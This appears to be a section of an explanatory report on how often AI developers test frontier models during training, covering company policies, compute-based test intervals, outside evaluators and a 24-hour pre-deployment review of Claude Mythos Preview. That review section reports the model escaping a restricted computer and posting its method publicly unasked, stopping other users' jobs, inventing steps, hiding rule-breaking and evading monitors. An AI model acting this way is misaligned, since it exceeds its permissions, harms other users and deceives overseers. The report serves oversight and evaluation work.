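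Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly available models and any models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automating research. Anthropic must also produce a separate analysis between reports if it releases a significantly more capable model, or if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analyzed. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

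The section on timing sets no compute interval. Its deadlines apply to models already in use, inside or outside the company, so a checkpoint not yet in use does not trigger them. The deadlines are also for publishing an analysis, not for running a test. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the rewrite, describes an advantage of Risk Reports over system cards, the reports that companies publish about individual models. Risk Reports also assess the overall level of risk and explain why the company decided to continue.

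Once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, including training data or processes that conflict with the company's published principles for its models. This would continuously monitor how people and AI systems train a model, so it would not depend on an interval between tests.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

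The other two companies also began with numerical intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version instead ties testing to deployment. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents used only inside the company if they represent a substantial advance in capability.

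Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By September 2025, the framework called for regular tests but specified no interval.

All three companies moved from numerical compute intervals to rules that leave more to their own judgment. This can make tests more relevant, because a company can test when it expects a model to have changed or when it is about to give the model more access. But outsiders have more difficulty telling whether the company has tested often enough.

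### What a compute rule means for one training run

Suppose a developer tests a model each time its compute has grown by a factor of k, and the last of these tests falls at the end of the run. The previous test took place when the model had used 1/k of the final compute, so

share of the run between the last two tests = 1 − 1/k

The last interval covers three quarters of the run with fourfold rises and half with twofold rises. The table applies this to the example run, whose chips work at a constant speed for 90 days. It also shows calendar rules that count from the start of the run.

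| Test required | Longest interval | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every sixfold rise in compute | 75 days | 781,000 | 12.5 trillion |
| At every fourfold rise in compute | 68 days | 703,000 | 11.3 trillion |
| At every twofold rise in compute | 45 days | 469,000 | 7.5 trillion |
| After every tenth of the run | 9 days | 94,000 | 1.5 trillion |
| Every six months | No test during the run | 937,500 | 15 trillion |

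The compute rows show the least favorable case. In practice, a developer counts from the last model it assessed, not from the start of the run. If the example run used ten times the effective compute of that model, it would reach the fourfold threshold on day 36, with 54 days left. If it used three times as much, the rule would require no test during training.

Spacing tests by ratios makes sense because, in the scaling laws described earlier, the loss falls by roughly the same percentage each time compute doubles. By this measure, a model improves about as much between days 45 and 90 as between days 22.5 and 45, so a test at each doubling divides the improvement into equal parts. However, a particular dangerous ability may not follow the average loss. This spacing also puts the longest interval between tests at the end of the run, when the model is most capable.

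A test that takes a month makes the interval harder to manage. Anthropic aimed to finish its comprehensive assessments within about a month of a model reaching the threshold. If the example run reached it on day 22.5, the result would arrive on day 52.5. By then, the model would have had 2.3 times as much training as the tested checkpoint. Under a twofold rule, it would pass the next threshold on day 45, before the first result arrived.

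Adding chips makes this problem worse by shortening the intervals between tests. With four times the batch size and four times the chips, the example run takes about 30 days, and the last interval under a fourfold rule shrinks to 22.5 days. A month-long test that began at the start of that interval would end about a week after training did.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Companies often test more than their rules require. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, describes tests on several snapshots taken at different points in training. Anthropic regularly ran automated audits of the model's behavior during training and automatically screened a significant share of its reinforcement learning rollouts. But most of the published results come from the final snapshot.

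Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff could use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early signs of Mythos Preview's abilities led the company to add a review before widespread internal use. For 24 hours, only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of internal tools in which it could act on its own. In the example run, 24 hours is about 10,400 steps.

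Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel. They tested whether the model could evade safeguards or would deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They also had it respond to a week of real prompts from Anthropic's coding agents and reviewed its recent behavior in reinforcement learning. Security experts tried to get it to steal its own parameters or the company's most important cryptographic keys, but it refused. In one variant of the audit, researchers suppressed the model's internal signs that it recognized a test.

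The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. They also noted, as warning signs, that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing and that it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out.

Anthropic made the model available internally on February 24, 2026, and later observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a restricted computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, it stopped similar jobs belonging to all users. In rare cases, it tried to hide that it had broken a rule.

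The review had not caught the most concerning of these behaviors. Anthropic gives several reasons:

- The automated auditor had trouble imitating the very long working sessions in which the problems occurred.
- Many of the worst behaviors were rare, so finding them required a large number of tests.
- A small group of testers could not use the model in as many different ways as the whole company did later.
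- The 24-hour limit encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures.

Even a large sample of transcripts can miss rare behavior. Clear cases of the model covering up its actions appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool. If the rate were exactly one in a million, 100,000 similar transcripts would have only about a 10% chance of containing a case, and testers would need about 3 million for a 95% chance. Testers may find the behavior sooner with tests designed to provoke it, but only if they know what to look for.

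More time would therefore have helped with only some of these problems. Running the same audit every day would not have revealed behavior that appears only in sessions the audit cannot simulate. Anthropic found the incidents by monitoring the model while staff were using it, so it discovered them after the model had been able to cause damage.

Anthropic considered the review worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on the review process before internal deployment and on monitoring during training. The report also lists limitations of its risk assessment, including the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

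### What outside testers can see

Outside testers usually work with a nearly finished model. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, half the time the EU Code gives as an example. The comparison is inexact because METR used its own tests only as a supplement and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

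For the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) recorded its observations on September 23 and found the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. The release followed 47 days later, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In a later assessment, METR called the snapshot it had tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that at least one later version existed. If Anthropic kept training the model after September, the September results may understate what the released version can do.

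Two new arrangements could let outsiders see models earlier. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

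It is still unclear whether these assessors will test models during training. At Anthropic, employee-level access would let them do so, and METR's staff have already examined much more internal information there than they had for their pre-release tests. At OpenAI, it depends on the scope of each agreement. At either company, assessors who can see a run in progress still need suitable tests and enough time to use them before the model changes.

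### Would more frequent tests be better?

Testing more often reduces how much training a developer may have to undo. In the earlier example, with three-day tests nine days apart, the developer lost 12 days of training. With tests 68 days apart, the loss could reach 71 days. If problems are equally likely to begin at any time, they go unnoticed for an average of 7.5 days with the shorter interval and 37 days with the longer one.

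Frequent tests are especially useful during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, when a model's behavior can change within a few steps. They also matter before internal use, because a model can do harm inside a company long before release. Testing thoroughly only before release would leave this period without thorough tests.

The main objection to frequent testing is that it takes time away from thorough testing. A team with 30 days for testing during a 90-day run can carry out ten three-day tests or one month-long test. The short tests would catch a visible change sooner, but they might all miss an ability that experts need weeks to draw out. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests in 2024, which supports this objection, although the decision rests on the company's own judgment of a single round of tests.

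The EU Code avoids part of this conflict by requiring both automated tests and longer assessments. Automated tests at frequent trigger points need little expert time unless they find something, and the developer can save the longer assessment for a new stage of training or wider access. This works only for problems that automated tests can detect. Monitoring during Mythos Preview's training showed the model exploiting flaws in its tasks, but Anthropic could not tell what this meant for how the model would behave in real use.

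Better preparation can also make a short test more thorough. After the Mythos Preview review, Anthropic concluded that it should rehearse its tests on an even earlier snapshot, so testers can fix technical problems before the 24 hours begin. It is also developing more tests that run in the same software its agents use for real work.
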